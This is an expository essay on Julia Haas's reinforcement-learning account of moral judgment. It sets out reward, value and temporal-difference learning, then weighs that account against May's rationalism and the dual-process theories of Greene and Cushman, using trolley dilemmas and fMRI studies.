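# Julia Haas's account of valuation in moral judgment

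## Reward, value and the main theories of moral judgment

Moral judgment is the evaluation of acts as right or wrong and of people as good or bad. People judge even strangers who have no effect on their lives. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, by May, Workman and colleagues, starts with the example of a reader who learns that a distant country refuses to admit asylum seekers and thinks this is clearly wrong, while a neighbour concludes the opposite. The mental process that leads each of them from the facts to a verdict could be a feeling, a piece of reasoning, or the application of a rule that the person could not state if asked.

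Julia Haas is a philosopher of cognitive science at Google DeepMind, formerly at Rhodes College. In *Valuation mechanisms in moral cognition* (2019), a *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* commentary on Joshua May's book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, Haas argued that the process behind moral judgment may be the same one brains use to assign value to options of any kind.

### Reward and value

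Haas takes her vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn which actions to take from the rewards and punishments that follow. An agent here is anything that makes choices and is affected by the results. For example, a plover chick leaves the nest and feeds itself within hours of hatching, with little help from its parents. The learning problem is how it could learn to do this by moving around and seeing what happens.

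Reward and value are near-synonyms in ordinary speech but have separate meanings in this field. Reward is how desirable a state or action is in itself, expressed as a number. Value is the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state or action, usually with later rewards counted for less. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, explains the difference with a cup of coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee. That value depends on what the agent does next, so grinding the beans has no value for someone who then leaves the house without making coffee.

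The distinction between reward and value lets a learner act sensibly when most steps bring no reward. It also underlies Haas's term "valuation", which means the mind's automatic assignment of reward and value to things, states and actions. Valuation is automatic in the sense that people don't decide, for example, how much to like coffee.

The source of rewards is less clear for animals than for machines. A programmer who trains an artificial agent writes the rewards in, like points in a video game, but a child or a plover receives no such score from the world. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the field for philosophers, mentions two possible explanations. Evolution may have supplied mechanisms that turn certain sensations, such as the taste of food, into pleasure or displeasure. People may also set goals for themselves, such as getting married, and find it rewarding to get closer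 to them. Haas endorses neither explanation and assumes only that minds somehow assign rewards below the level of awareness.

### How a learner updates its values

A learner starts with poor estimates of value and has to improve them. The obvious method is to make a prediction, wait for the outcome and correct the prediction according to how far off it was. Temporal-difference learning, the method that matters most for Haas, is quicker because it corrects each prediction against the next one without waiting for the outcome. She borrows an illustration from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%. On Tuesday, with more information, the forecaster lowers it to 60%. The forecaster can see before Saturday that Monday's figure was probably too high, and can already lower the estimate for future Mondays that look the same.

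The simplest version of the rule, as the online tutorial *Temporal Difference Learning* sets it out, is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, V(s) is its estimate of that state's value, and the arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The agent acts, receives an immediate reward r, and lands in a new state s′, whose estimated value is V(s′). The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 and typically from 0.9 to 0.99, reduces the weight given to future reward. So r + γV(s′) is a better-informed estimate of what s was worth, and the bracket is the prediction error, the gap between this estimate and the old one. The learning rate α (alpha), typically between 0.01 and 0.5, sets how much of that gap the agent closes in one step. For the forecaster, with no reward before Saturday, no discounting and α at 0.5, Monday's estimate of 90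 becomes 90 + 0.5(60 − 90), which is 75.

Brains seem to do something similar. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that the firing of dopamine neurons in mammals closely follows the prediction error in this rule, the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets. Haas treats that finding as the most significant link between the algorithms and real minds. She adds that her use of the framework does not depend on it, since reinforcement learning could still be a useful way to think about decisions even if the brain did not literally run the algorithm.

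### Three systems for choosing

Behavioural and neural evidence suggests that humans and other animals have at least three mechanisms for turning values into behaviour.

The Pavlovian system produces automatic approach to attractive things and withdrawal from aversive ones. The relevant response in Pavlov's dog is its unlearned salivation at food, rather than the better-known salivation at a bell. Pavlovian responses are close to reflexes and, like reflexes, are hard to change. Chickens, for example, will keep pecking at a feeder through hundreds of trials in which it gives no seed. An animal can learn that a new stimulus predicts something bad, but its response to that prediction stays fixed. Crockett (2013) points out in *Models of morality* that one such response is to stop acting altogether, which is a decent policy when some available actions might end badly.

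The model-free system stores a value for each action in each context, built up from past outcomes. If pressing a button has brought a reward before, the stored value of pressing it in that setting is high. The system contains no representation of what the button does. Choosing takes little computation because the system only compares stored values, but those values can be out of date. Experimenters show this by training a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feeding it elsewhere until it wants no more, and then returning it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing.

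The model-based system represents possible actions and their outcomes and calculates which course of action has the highest value. It is usually pictured as a decision tree, like the one a chess player uses to consider a move, the possible replies and the moves after that. The calculation takes any change in the tree into account immediately, but it can require a lot of computation. With thirty options at each step, looking three steps ahead already means considering 27,000 sequences.

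The three systems usually favor the same action. When they don't, the models Crockett describes add up the values from all three and convert the totals into probabilities, so the action with the higher total is more likely to be chosen, but not certain to be. She compares the systems to experts who each vote. The systems can also interfere with one another before their values are combined. A Pavlovian recoil from a bad outcome can stop the search of a decision tree at that point, so any good outcomes further along that branch are left out of the calculation.

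### The child who hits

Crockett suggests that young children learn that hitting and pushing are bad largely from the punishment and the other child's distress that follow. The update rule shows how this could work. Suppose an adult punishes a child for hitting a playmate, the reward is −10, and the learning rate is 0.5. Nothing further follows, so the term for later reward is zero. The model-free system stores values for actions in contexts, so V here is the value of hitting a playmate, and it starts at 0.

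After the first punishment, the new value is 0 + 0.5(−10 − 0) = −5. If the child hits again and receives the same punishment, the prediction error is smaller because the child already partly expects it, and the new value is −5 + 0.5(−10 − (−5)) = −7.5. A third round would bring the value to −8.75, and further rounds would move it closer to −10.

Suppose the playmate now reaches for a hot stove, and a smack on the hand would prevent a burn. If this counts as the same context for the child, the stored value of hitting is still −7.5 and the value of doing nothing is still 0. On model-free values alone, the child doesn't hit. The stove doesn't change the stored value of hitting, which is based on past punishments and contains no information about stoves.

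A model-based calculation gives the opposite result. Say the child rates the playmate's burn at −20 and the sting of a smack at −2. Once the child understands that the stove is hot and that the playmate will be burned without the smack, the smack wins by 18 points. If the child simply adds the two sets of values together, the smack still wins, by −9.5 to −20, but the margin falls to 10.5 points because the old aversion still counts against the smack, even though the child has every reason to give it.

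The stored value changes only through experience or a substitute for it. If the child smacks the hand and earns praise worth +10, the value of hitting rises from −7.5 to +1.25 in a single step, because the learning rate of 0.5 is high. At a rate of 0.1, the value would take six such episodes to rise above zero. Children also learn from watching others and from what parents tell them, and Crockett notes that a model-based system can retrain model-free values by simulating outcomes offline. The aversion is therefore slow to change but not permanent, which distinguishes it from a Pavlovian response.

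### Switch and Footbridge

Much of the research on moral judgment uses two imaginary cases in which sacrificing one person would save five. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept the sacrifice in Switch and reject it in Footbridge.

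Philosophers call the judgment that we should sacrifice the one person "utilitarian" because it favours the greatest overall welfare. They call the refusal to do so "deontological" because it fits a rule against killing that holds whatever the consequences. These labels describe the verdicts, so a person who gives a utilitarian answer need not believe in utilitarianism.

The physical act seems to matter a good deal. In a variant that Crockett discusses, the bystander drops the person onto the track by flipping a switch that opens a trapdoor. People object to this much less than to the push, although the same person dies in the same way for the same purpose. Any theory of moral judgment therefore has to explain why people do not judge only by the number of deaths, and why they find pushing someone worse than using a switch.

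### Four accounts of the verdict

Psychological sentimentalism is the view that automatic gut feelings produce most moral judgments and that people mostly use reasoning to justify them afterwards. Its defenders include Jonathan Haidt, Shaun Nichols and Jesse Prinz. Haidt and other researchers asked people about acts that harm nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or eating a pet that a car has run over. Most people condemned such acts at once and then struggled to explain why. On this view, people in the footbridge case likewise recoil from the push first and then look for a reason.

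Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, holds in his dual-process theory that controlled deliberation drives utilitarian answers, while fast emotional responses, relatively insensitive to consequences, drive deontological ones. Footbridge triggers a strong emotional response and Switch does not, so people usually answer from deliberation in Switch and from emotion in Footbridge. Greene developed the theory around a 2001 experiment in which he and his collaborators scanned the brains of people answering such dilemmas.

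In 2013, the psychologist Fiery Cushman kept the two processes but distinguished them differently. He rejected a split between emotion and reason because each process requires both. Knowing that five lives outnumber one moves people to act only if those lives matter to them, and an aversion to pushing requires the mind to recognise a push. In Cushman's account, the model-based process assigns value to outcomes, so it favours saving the five in either case. The model-free process assigns value to actions based on their history. Pushing people has a history of harm, on playgrounds and in films, whereas flipping switches has hardly any. His wider account also includes rules that people learn from their society. Habits can persist where those rules don't apply. May and colleagues cite his example of American tourists who keep tipping in countries where no norm requires it. Greene (2017) has since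 adopted the distinction between model-based and model-free learning.

May's rationalism holds that moral judgment often rests on inference from general principles, much of it unconscious. This is a claim about psychology, and it does not require people to deliberate or even to be able to state the principle. English speakers follow rules of grammar that few of them could write down, and the principles behind moral judgments might be hidden in the same way. One candidate is that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming someone as a side effect. The person on the footbridge is a means, since their body stops the trolley, while the worker on the side track dies as a side effect of saving the others. Someone who had absorbed this principle could register that difference, apply the principle and suddenly feel convinced that pushing is wrong, without being aware of the steps.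 In a 2019 commentary, Haas disputes whether the evidence requires any such principle.

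## Haas's argument against rule-based moral judgment, and May's reply

May's case for rationalism draws on experiments showing that people take consequences into account when they make moral judgments. People also object more to harm inflicted by direct physical contact, and more to harm that serves as a means than to harm that is a by-product. May takes this pattern as a sign that people apply general principles, because gut feelings alone don't seem able to produce it.

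Haas accepts the pattern but disputes that it shows moral judgment relies on general principles. Ruling out emotion would show that moral judgment depends on inference only if there were no other explanation, and Haas proposes one. The mechanisms that assign value to all kinds of options could also respond to consequences, personal harm and the other factors, without any stored principle about harm. If they can, May's evidence fits both explanations and doesn't show which is correct.

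Haas's argument shows only that this evidence doesn't settle whether people have moral rules in their heads and use them. In *Defending optimistic rationalism*, May (2019) replies to Haas and the book's other commentators by elaborating on his conception of moral reasoning and explaining how rationalism can capture insights that supposedly only sentimentalists and followers of David Hume can explain. A decisive answer to Haas would need evidence that favours rules over valuation, or a reason to think that valuation alone could never amount to moral judgment.

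An example in Haas's earlier *Neuroeconomics and Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 post for the Neuroethics Blog, illustrates the alternative to following rules. A shopper named Barbara is reaching for her usual pasta when she remembers that an executive at the company made a homophobic statement. She likes the pasta's price and flavour, but she prefers to buy from companies that support LGBTQ communities. She notices that a more expensive brand is on sale and buys that, without deciding what she will buy in future. A strict rule against buying from such companies would have made the sale irrelevant. Barbara seems instead to weigh her moral preference together with price and flavour. But the example is about choosing what to buy, so it leaves open whether people judge others by the same kind of weighing.

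### Consequences and personal harm

Haas's account easily explains judgments based on consequences. A model-based system that assigns value to lives and can predict what the switch does will favour saving five over one. It doesn't need the principle "save the greater number", just as a rat doesn't need a principle about food to prefer five pellets to one.

For personal harm, Haas can draw on Cushman's *From moral concern to moral constraint* (2015), which explains people's reluctance in Footbridge by a negative value attached to direct physical harm itself, regardless of its consequences. Ayars's *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (2016) describes a supporting experiment in which Cushman and his collaborators asked people to smack a baby doll on a table or point a fake gun at an experimenter. The participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of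 aversion, although they knew nobody would be hurt. Performing these actions was also more aversive than watching them. Someone watching can imagine an injured baby just as well, so some of the aversion seems to be to the action itself and not to its imagined result. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, report that people rely especially on model-free learning when learning which of their actions hurt someone else.

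Crockett also gives the Pavlovian system a role. A push brings to mind screams, a frightened face and gore, which can trigger that system's tendency to hold still. She links these aversive predictions to the brain chemical serotonin, and researchers have found that enhancing serotonin function makes people more likely to reject the sacrifice. Stress, which shifts control from model-based to model-free systems, has the same effect. Both results fit her account, but they would also fit Greene's older view that fast emotions drive the refusal, so they don't favour valuation in particular.

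Ayars, whose paper Haas cites in the commentary, doubts that learning from punishment can explain the verdict on Footbridge. About 90% of people condemn the push, as do children as young as three, and it would be surprising if nearly everyone had had the right experiences by that age. If people learned the aversion to violence from punishment, boys might also be expected to grow up with a stronger aversion than girls, because they use more physical force and see more violence on screens. Yet in an online study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to accept the sacrifice in cases like Footbridge.

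One possible answer, which Ayars mentions, is that a small amount of experience is enough. The update rule gives some reason to expect this. In the example of the child who hits, three punishments took the value of hitting from 0 to −8.75, and further punishments could never take it past −10. With a learning rate that high, a sheltered child and a child from a rough school could end up with nearly the same aversion. In the long run, the aversion depends more on how badly hitting usually turns out than on how often it happens. Boys' rough play may often end without tears or punishment, so the comparison between men and women is weak evidence. Ayars is right, though, that nobody had shown how much experience it takes.

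People object to pushing the man off the bridge with a long pole as much as to pushing him by hand, which is a further problem for the account because hardly anyone has a history of pushing people with poles. Cushman (2013) predicted that unusual ways of doing harm would seem less bad, and gave the example of pushing someone with one's buttocks. He also allows that model-free values can attach to abstract actions such as "harm a person", which would cover the pole. But that description also covers dropping someone through a trapdoor, which people find less objectionable than the push. The learned action therefore has to include pushing with a pole but exclude using a trapdoor. "Push a person" might work, but the account would then need an independent reason to expect people to learn at that level of abstraction.

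### Means and by-products

The difference between harm as a means and harm as a by-product is the hardest part of the pattern to explain without a principle. Philosophers have a well-known principle for it, the Doctrine of Double Effect. It permits some harms that an agent foresees but doesn't intend, provided the agent can't achieve the good result without them and they aren't out of proportion to the good.

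Crockett offers an explanation that doesn't rely on the doctrine. She compares Switch with the trapdoor case, which has the same order of events as Footbridge but no push. In both Switch and the trapdoor case, the bystander flips a switch, one person dies and five live, yet people judge flipping the switch more harshly in the trapdoor case. She attributes this difference to pruning, the Pavlovian recoil that stops the search of a decision tree when it reaches something bad.

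She takes the idea of pruning from research on planning that had nothing to do with morality. Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had people plan sequences of moves that won or lost points. Their model of the results combined pruning with a learned attraction to certain states. One move lost 20 points but opened the way to a large reward, and people took it 90% of the time when they had enough moves left to collect the reward. With only one move left, they could gain 20 points by choosing a different move, but they still chose the losing one on about 40% of such trials. Pavlovian reactions can evidently distort planning even when the right answer is simple.

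For the moral cases, suppose that each life counts for 1 and that doing nothing scores 0. The two trees then look like this.

```
SWITCH
flip the switch
 ├── trolley leaves the main track: five live (+5)
 └── trolley enters the side track: one dies (−1)   [pruning starts here]

TRAPDOOR
flip the switch
 └── man falls onto the track: one dies (−1)        [pruning starts here]
      └── his body stops the trolley: five live (+5)
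```

In Switch, the death is on its own branch, so pruning removes it and leaves the five survivors in the total. In the trapdoor case, the five survive only because the man's body stops the trolley. Their rescue comes after his death on the same branch, so pruning removes both. Crockett describes pruning as a reduction in weight, which need not reach zero.

| Strength of pruning | Switch | Trapdoor |
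|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Pruned outcomes count half | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| Pruned outcomes count for nothing | 5 | 0 |

The calculation produces a difference between the cases without using any principle about means, which is the kind of result Haas needs.

Because the value of using the trapdoor never falls below zero, pruning can make people less keen to use it but can't make them refuse. The refusal has to come from the other systems, for example from a Pavlovian tendency to hold still. Crockett does not discuss these consequences of the arithmetic.

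Pruning also gives too little weight to deaths that are by-products. Suppose there are six people on the side track. Without pruning, diverting the trolley scores 5 − 6 = −1, so the bystander shouldn't divert it. If pruned outcomes count half, it scores 5 − 3 = +2, so the bystander should kill six people to save five. The score would stay positive with up to nine people on the side track. It's hard to believe that people judge this way, and the Doctrine of Double Effect's proportionality condition explicitly rules it out. Weaker pruning reduces the problem, but it also shrinks the gap that pruning was supposed to explain.

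The model would do better if the death kept its full weight and pruning removed only what comes after it. The trapdoor would then score −1 and Switch 4, so the model would rule out the trapdoor, allow Switch, and rule out killing six to save five. But even this version depends on counting the five survivors as a gain. If deaths count as losses instead, flipping the switch scores −1 in both cases and doing nothing scores −5. Pruning then has no reward to remove after the man's death, so the two cases get the same scores. Pruning therefore explains the distinction only for people who see the rescue as a gain, and the trolley stories don't require anyone to see it that way.

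Cushman instead argued in 2013 that people learn from experience that choosing "harm a person" as a step in a plan tends to end in distress and reprimands, whereas choosing "divert a train" doesn't. Ayars objects that the bystander in Switch also knows that someone will die, so the comparison should be between harm that people intend and harm that they merely foresee. Children get into trouble for both. A child who yanks a toy from the bottom of a shelf, knowing that everything else will fall and break, can expect a scolding even though they didn't aim to break anything. The cases in which the doctrine would excuse the harm seem too rare to teach a child the difference.

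Ayars also cites 2009 experiments in which Greene and colleagues found that physical force makes verdicts harsher only when the harm is intended. If a verdict simply sums the systems' outputs, an aversion to using force should count against the act whether or not the harm is intended. A principle against intentional harm, with force as an aggravating factor, would fit this result more easily.

Haas's claim that valuation can produce the whole pattern is therefore convincing for consequences, plausible for personal harm and doubtful for means and by-products. Her argument still shows that May can't infer that people use rules just by ruling out emotion, but it doesn't show that the two explanations are equally good.

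### From better and worse to right and wrong

Even if valuation reproduced every verdict in the trolley cases, disliking an act isn't the same as thinking it wrong. Ayars illustrates this with Sam, who has coffee at the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. The value Sam's model-free system stores for going to cafés would drop steeply, and he might never visit one again. But he wouldn't think that people who still go to cafés are doing something wrong. Presumably the participants who smacked the doll didn't think they had done wrong either.

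Ayars suggests that to judge an act wrong, people must also notice that it breaks a rule, and that perhaps aversion then gives the broken rule its force. Valuation would still have an important role, but the account would again rely on the rules that Haas's alternative was supposed to do without.

More generally, valuation ranks options from better to worse, but moral judgment also gives acts a deontic status by classing them as required, permitted or forbidden. The ranking doesn't by itself determine an act's status.

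In one case, a woman with a free Saturday can help a friend move house, worth 3, or volunteer at a food bank, worth 5. Her valuation system ranks the food bank higher. This could mean that she must volunteer there and that helping her friend would be wrong, or that she may do either and the food bank is simply the better choice. Most people would say the latter. In another case with the same values, a doctor can give a patient a drug that relieves the pain, worth 3, or one that also cures the disease, worth 5, at the same cost and risk. Most people would say that the doctor must give the cure. The verdicts differ although the values are the same, so the step from values to verdicts must depend on something besides the values.

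Treating every option valued below zero as forbidden won't fill the gap. Sam values going to a café far below zero, but he doesn't think it is forbidden. If deaths count as losses, both options in Switch have values below zero, but most people judge one of them permissible.

A defender of Haas could say instead that the numbers in the two stories differ. The doctor who withholds a cure can expect blame, but the woman who helps her friend can't, and a learner who has experienced blame will have included it in the values. This is probably Haas's best answer, and it might explain how children learn the verdicts of the people around them. But it assumes that those people already distinguish forbidden acts from merely second-best ones.

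In 2015, Cushman noticed a related difficulty in his own approach. Model-free values can explain why murder always feels highly undesirable. But because these values exist to be traded off against one another, they can't easily explain why murder would feel strictly forbidden even when the alternative has a worse value. He considers three possible explanations. The value might be so strong that it feels absolute, although a murder scored at −1,000 would still be preferable to an alternative scored at −1,001. The value might attach to a rule whose content is law-like, which concedes a good deal to May. Or the feeling of an absolute limit might come from somewhere else, such as the way people judge one another.

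### Judging other people

Judgments of others suggest another objection to Haas. People condemn strangers, historical figures and characters in novels without having any choice to make themselves. A reader who thinks a fictional murderer did wrong isn't deciding whether to murder anyone. Systems for selecting one's own actions seem to have no role in such judgments.

Part of this objection does not apply to Haas's account, because valuation in her sense covers things and states as well as actions. A mind can assign a low value to a murder in a novel, or to a bad smell, without having anything to decide. It is harder to explain how a low value leads to condemnation. An earthquake that kills a hundred people is terrible, but nobody thinks the earthquake acted wrongly. Cushman notes that people's judgments of others depend in large part on who caused the harm and whether they meant to. An account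 based on value has to explain why cause and intent matter so much.

Cushman and his collaborators suggest that people judge others by imagining themselves doing the same thing and noticing how much it bothers them. Ayars describes their test, which used two questionnaires. One measured aversion to harmless versions of violent acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a fake knife in a play. The other measured aversion to bad outcomes, such as seeing a football player break a leg. Only aversion to the acts predicted whether people would reject sacrifices in moral dilemmas. Ayars points out that this is a correlation, and that people who take the rule against killing especially seriously might both condemn the sacrifice and dislike the pretend stabbing.

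Other evidence is mixed. People will pay to correct an inequality that affects only others, and this involves the anterior insula, a brain region that also responds to unfair offers made to oneself. But psychopaths' moral judgments are similar to everyone else's, although their behaviour is very different. If people judged others mainly by consulting their own reluctance, psychopaths should judge much more leniently than they do. Cushman concludes that the relationship between "he shouldn't" and "I won't" is still uncertain, so the objection stands but is far from decisive.

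### What would be left for rationalism

Other animals share these valuation mechanisms, so if they lack moral judgment, something else must explain why humans have it. It is disputable whether other animals do lack it, but even if they do, the argument shows only that the shared mechanisms aren't sufficient. Humans could still use them to make moral judgments, just as they use lungs and a larynx to speak, though many animals have both and can't talk. Haas could say that the same mechanisms have richer material to work with in humans, such as language, other people's intentions and a long education in what earns blame. A rationalist could reply that this material includes moral rules, and the disagreement would then be about what people learn and the form in which they store it.

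Rationalists could also try to absorb valuation as a form of reasoning, much as May absorbs insights from sentimentalism. A model-based system represents a situation, works out what would follow from each act and reaches a conclusion, often without the person's awareness. This process can fairly be described as unconscious reasoning. But defending rationalism this way gives up the part that Haas attacked, inference from general principles, because a system that calculates the value of each option afresh may make no such inferences.

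Rules and learned values can also work together. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025) reports four experiments testing whether people learn, from the results of past decisions, when to follow a moral rule and when to weigh costs and benefits. If they do, reinforcement learning governs how much people trust their rules. A general learning mechanism would then shape moral judgment, as Haas argues, even though some of those judgments apply a rule, as May argues.

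## Whether moral judgment uses the same mechanisms as other choices

Haas's objection to May requires only that general valuation mechanisms might produce moral verdicts. Whether they do is an empirical question, and most of the relevant experiments use brain scanners. The results are easy to misread because researchers can mean three different things when they call moral judgment "domain-general".

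People who say that moral judgment uses the same mechanisms as other choices may mean that both activate the same brain areas. They may mean that both involve the same computation, such as weighing the size of a benefit against what must be given up for it. Or they may mean that moral judgment requires nothing beyond assigning values. Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others. Two brain areas can run the same computation on different information, and a computation shared with other choices might be only part of a moral judgment that also requires a rule.

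Haas's account depends most on the claim that moral judgment requires nothing beyond valuation, because May can accept that values contribute to moral judgment. Her account would suffer less if moral judgment used separate brain areas, though that would weaken the idea that it relies on mechanisms the brain already has.

### Multiplying lives by probabilities

Shenhav and Greene (2010), in *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms to Integrate Representations of Probability*, scanned 34 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The participants judged whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save a larger group. The size of the group and the probabilities varied between cases, so the researchers could calculate an expected number of lives for each. For example, if ten people each have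 a 50% chance of dying, the expected loss is five lives.

Activity followed this expected value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), behind the lower forehead, and in the ventral striatum, deeper in the brain. Activity in the insula followed only probability. Other researchers had already found similar responses in people and animals choosing between amounts of money or food. Shenhav told the Harvard Gazette (2010) that life-and-death decisions seem to depend on structures that evolved for "more basic, self-interested decisions about things like obtaining calories".

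This supports the claim about shared brain areas and, for one part of moral judgment, the claim about shared computation. But the comparison with money and food relied on other researchers' experiments. People can also calculate the same expected number of lives and still disagree about whether the sacrifice is right. The study therefore shows where the brain calculates that number, but not where it judges whether the sacrifice is right.

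*Emotional and Utilitarian Appraisals of Moral Dilemmas Are Encoded in Separate Areas* (Hutcherson, Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues, 2015) came closer to that part. According to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch, 28 participants rated acts such as torturing a terrorist from appealing to appalling and, separately, from beneficial to costly. They then judged how appropriate it would be to do something terrible for a greater good. The emotional ratings correlated with activity in areas including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. The ratings of costs and benefits correlated with activity in the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain, and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. The overall judgment correlated with activity in the vmPFC.

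The researchers concluded that the brain makes the two appraisals separately and combines them in the vmPFC. Haas would expect the brain to combine unlike considerations into one overall value. Greene could expect this result too, since the two appraisals look a good deal like his emotional and deliberative responses. Because the participants rated only moral cases, the study can't show that they would combine price and flavour in the same way.

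### Lives and money in the same people

A better test has the same people make moral and non-moral choices of the same form. Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021) ran one with 25 students in Zurich, in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*. In the financial task, students chose between 20 Swiss francs today and up to 120 francs 1 to 180 days later. In the moral task, they decided whether to end a coma patient's life support and use the organs to save one to ten other people. The patient's criminal record ranged from no crimes to serial murder.

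The researchers fitted both sets of choices with the same formula:

value = amount ÷ (1 + K × D)

For money, the amount is the sum on offer, D is how long the delay feels to the student, and K is how much delays matter to that student. For lives, the amount is the number of people saved, D is how the student rates the patient's record, and K is how much the record matters. If K × D is 1, then 60 francs later is worth 30 now, and saving six people counts as much as saving three.

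The formula fitted closely in both tasks, with an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) of 0.98 for money and 0.96 for lives. This is good evidence for a shared form of computation and against some simple rules. A student who followed "never kill a patient" or "always save the greater number", or who agreed to the sacrifice whenever it saved some minimum number of people, such as four, would have ignored the criminal record. The students instead weighed the record against the number. The format may have encouraged this, though, because they faced the same dilemma repeatedly, with only these two things changing.

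The scans supported Haas's account much less. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked financial value. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction, the posterior cingulate cortex and the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex tracked the moral value of leaving the patient alone, significantly more strongly than it tracked financial value. The researchers looked for areas that tracked both kinds of value and found none. These results count against the claim that moral and non-moral values share the same brain areas.

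Ugazio and colleagues still describe part of moral valuation as domain-general. Activity in areas such as the insula tracked the value of saving the larger group, and did not track it significantly more strongly than it tracked the value of money. But the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two kinds of valuation share a mechanism, especially since the direct search for overlap found none.

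They also found no correlation between students' discount rates for money and for lives (r = −0.05), and they take this as a hint that the two kinds of valuation are independent. But with 25 students, only a correlation of about 0.4 or more would have reached the usual threshold for significance, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. Even a real absence of correlation wouldn't show that the mechanisms differ, because someone can be impatient about money and strict about killing while weighing both in the same way.

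The tasks involving lives and money also differed in ways other than morality. The money went to the student and the organs went to strangers, and one task was medical and the other financial. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their design which difference matters. Choosing a present for a friend might also engage the temporoparietal junction, since this area is active when people think about what others believe and want.

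### Choosing the worse of two acts

Participants in both Zurich tasks decided what to do, but Haas's claim is about moral judgment, which includes judging acts that one has no part in. Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, tested something closer to this. Participants first rated how serious a moral violation each of a set of pictures showed. In the scanner, they then saw the pictures in pairs. In some blocks of trials they chose the picture with the worse violation, and in others the picture that covered more of the background. They saw the same pictures for both questions.

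The researchers modelled the choices with a drift-diffusion model. In this kind of model, the brain gathers noisy evidence for each option until the total reaches a threshold, and the person then answers. Evidence builds up more slowly when the options are close, so people take longer to choose between two pictures rated 80 and 75 for wrongness than between two rated 80 and 20. The researchers tested four versions of the model, and the same one fitted both moral and perceptual choices best. People who were more cautious in one task, meaning they had a higher threshold, also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.54.

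The brain areas again differed. The right posterior temporoparietal junction, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex were more active during close moral choices. During close perceptual choices, activity changed in visual areas and in a separate part of the temporoparietal junction. No area responded significantly to both kinds of close choice. Areas whose activity followed response time did overlap, which suggests that both tasks use some general process for producing an answer.

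The separation isn't a direct problem for Haas, because judging size isn't a choice between things that one values. It is more difficult for her that Zhu and colleagues found no significant response in either the vmPFC or the striatum to how wrong the chosen picture was. They suggest that these areas are involved when people must compare unlike things, such as money and another person's pain, whereas their participants compared only one wrong with another.

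If that is correct, the classical valuation areas help people decide what to do when morality competes with other goods, but people may not need them to see that one act is worse than another. Haas would have a good account of moral choice but a weaker one of moral judgment. The evidence for this is still thin. An fMRI study can miss activity that is there. Grueschow and Christian Ruff also worked on both this study and the one with the coma patients, so the two aren't fully independent. And Shenhav and Greene did find vmPFC activity when people judged cases that involved only lives. Haas can also reply that valuation is a kind of process and could take place in the temporoparietal junction, in which case moral judgment would share a computation with other choices but not the same brain areas.

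### Two processes or three systems

Greene co-wrote the 2010 study, so he must differ from Haas on something other than general valuation. In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, he describes his field as the study of how the brain's core systems work together on problems that people call "moral" for reasons unrelated to neuroscience.

Greene and Haas divide those systems differently. Greene's original dual-process theory has two processes, one emotional and one deliberative. Haas uses the Pavlovian, model-free and model-based systems, which differ in how they arrive at a value, and any of the three can involve emotion. Greene later adopted the distinction between model-free and model-based learning, which brought his view close to hers. The main remaining difference is that Haas includes the Pavlovian system.

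The original theory makes a bolder prediction than Haas's account by tying utilitarian verdicts to deliberation and deontological verdicts to quick emotion. On a valuation account, a habit can favour any action that has turned out well in the past, whichever moral theory would approve of it. Telling a white lie to spare a friend's feelings has the better consequences and comes easily to most people, while refusing to tell it takes some effort. May and colleagues point out that researchers have built dilemmas of this sort, in which the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one. The valuation account handles these cases better, but if any system can support any verdict, the account predicts very little unless someone specifies the values in advance.

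The three-system account allows a test that the two-process theory doesn't suggest. May and colleagues propose giving people a trolley problem repeatedly. If their verdicts gradually changed, their original reluctance would likely have come from the model-free system; if not, the Pavlovian system would be a better candidate.

Much of the evidence for dual-process theory has been challenged. Greene's early experiments used about 60 dilemmas, and a reanalysis found that a handful of them produced the difference in response times between personal and impersonal harm. Some people who give utilitarian answers also seem to mind pushing someone less, rather than care more about the five who would survive. This is unsurprising if people weigh the value of five lives against an aversion to pushing, since either a weak aversion or a strong concern for life can lead to the utilitarian answer.

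*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a recent critique of dual-process theory, concentrates on the prefrontal cortex. It discusses six patients with damage to an area that Greene had linked to the mental control behind utilitarian decisions. On his theory, they should have given fewer utilitarian answers than other people, but in cases like Footbridge they gave more.

These patients are a problem for the valuation account too. May and colleagues associate the model-based system mainly with the vmPFC, which was damaged in these patients. If that system inclines people to save the five, damaging it should make them less willing to push. A defender could answer that the model-free system also depends on nearby parts of the prefrontal cortex, so the damage may have weakened the aversion to pushing more than the inclination to save the five. That is possible, but it would need independent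 evidence.

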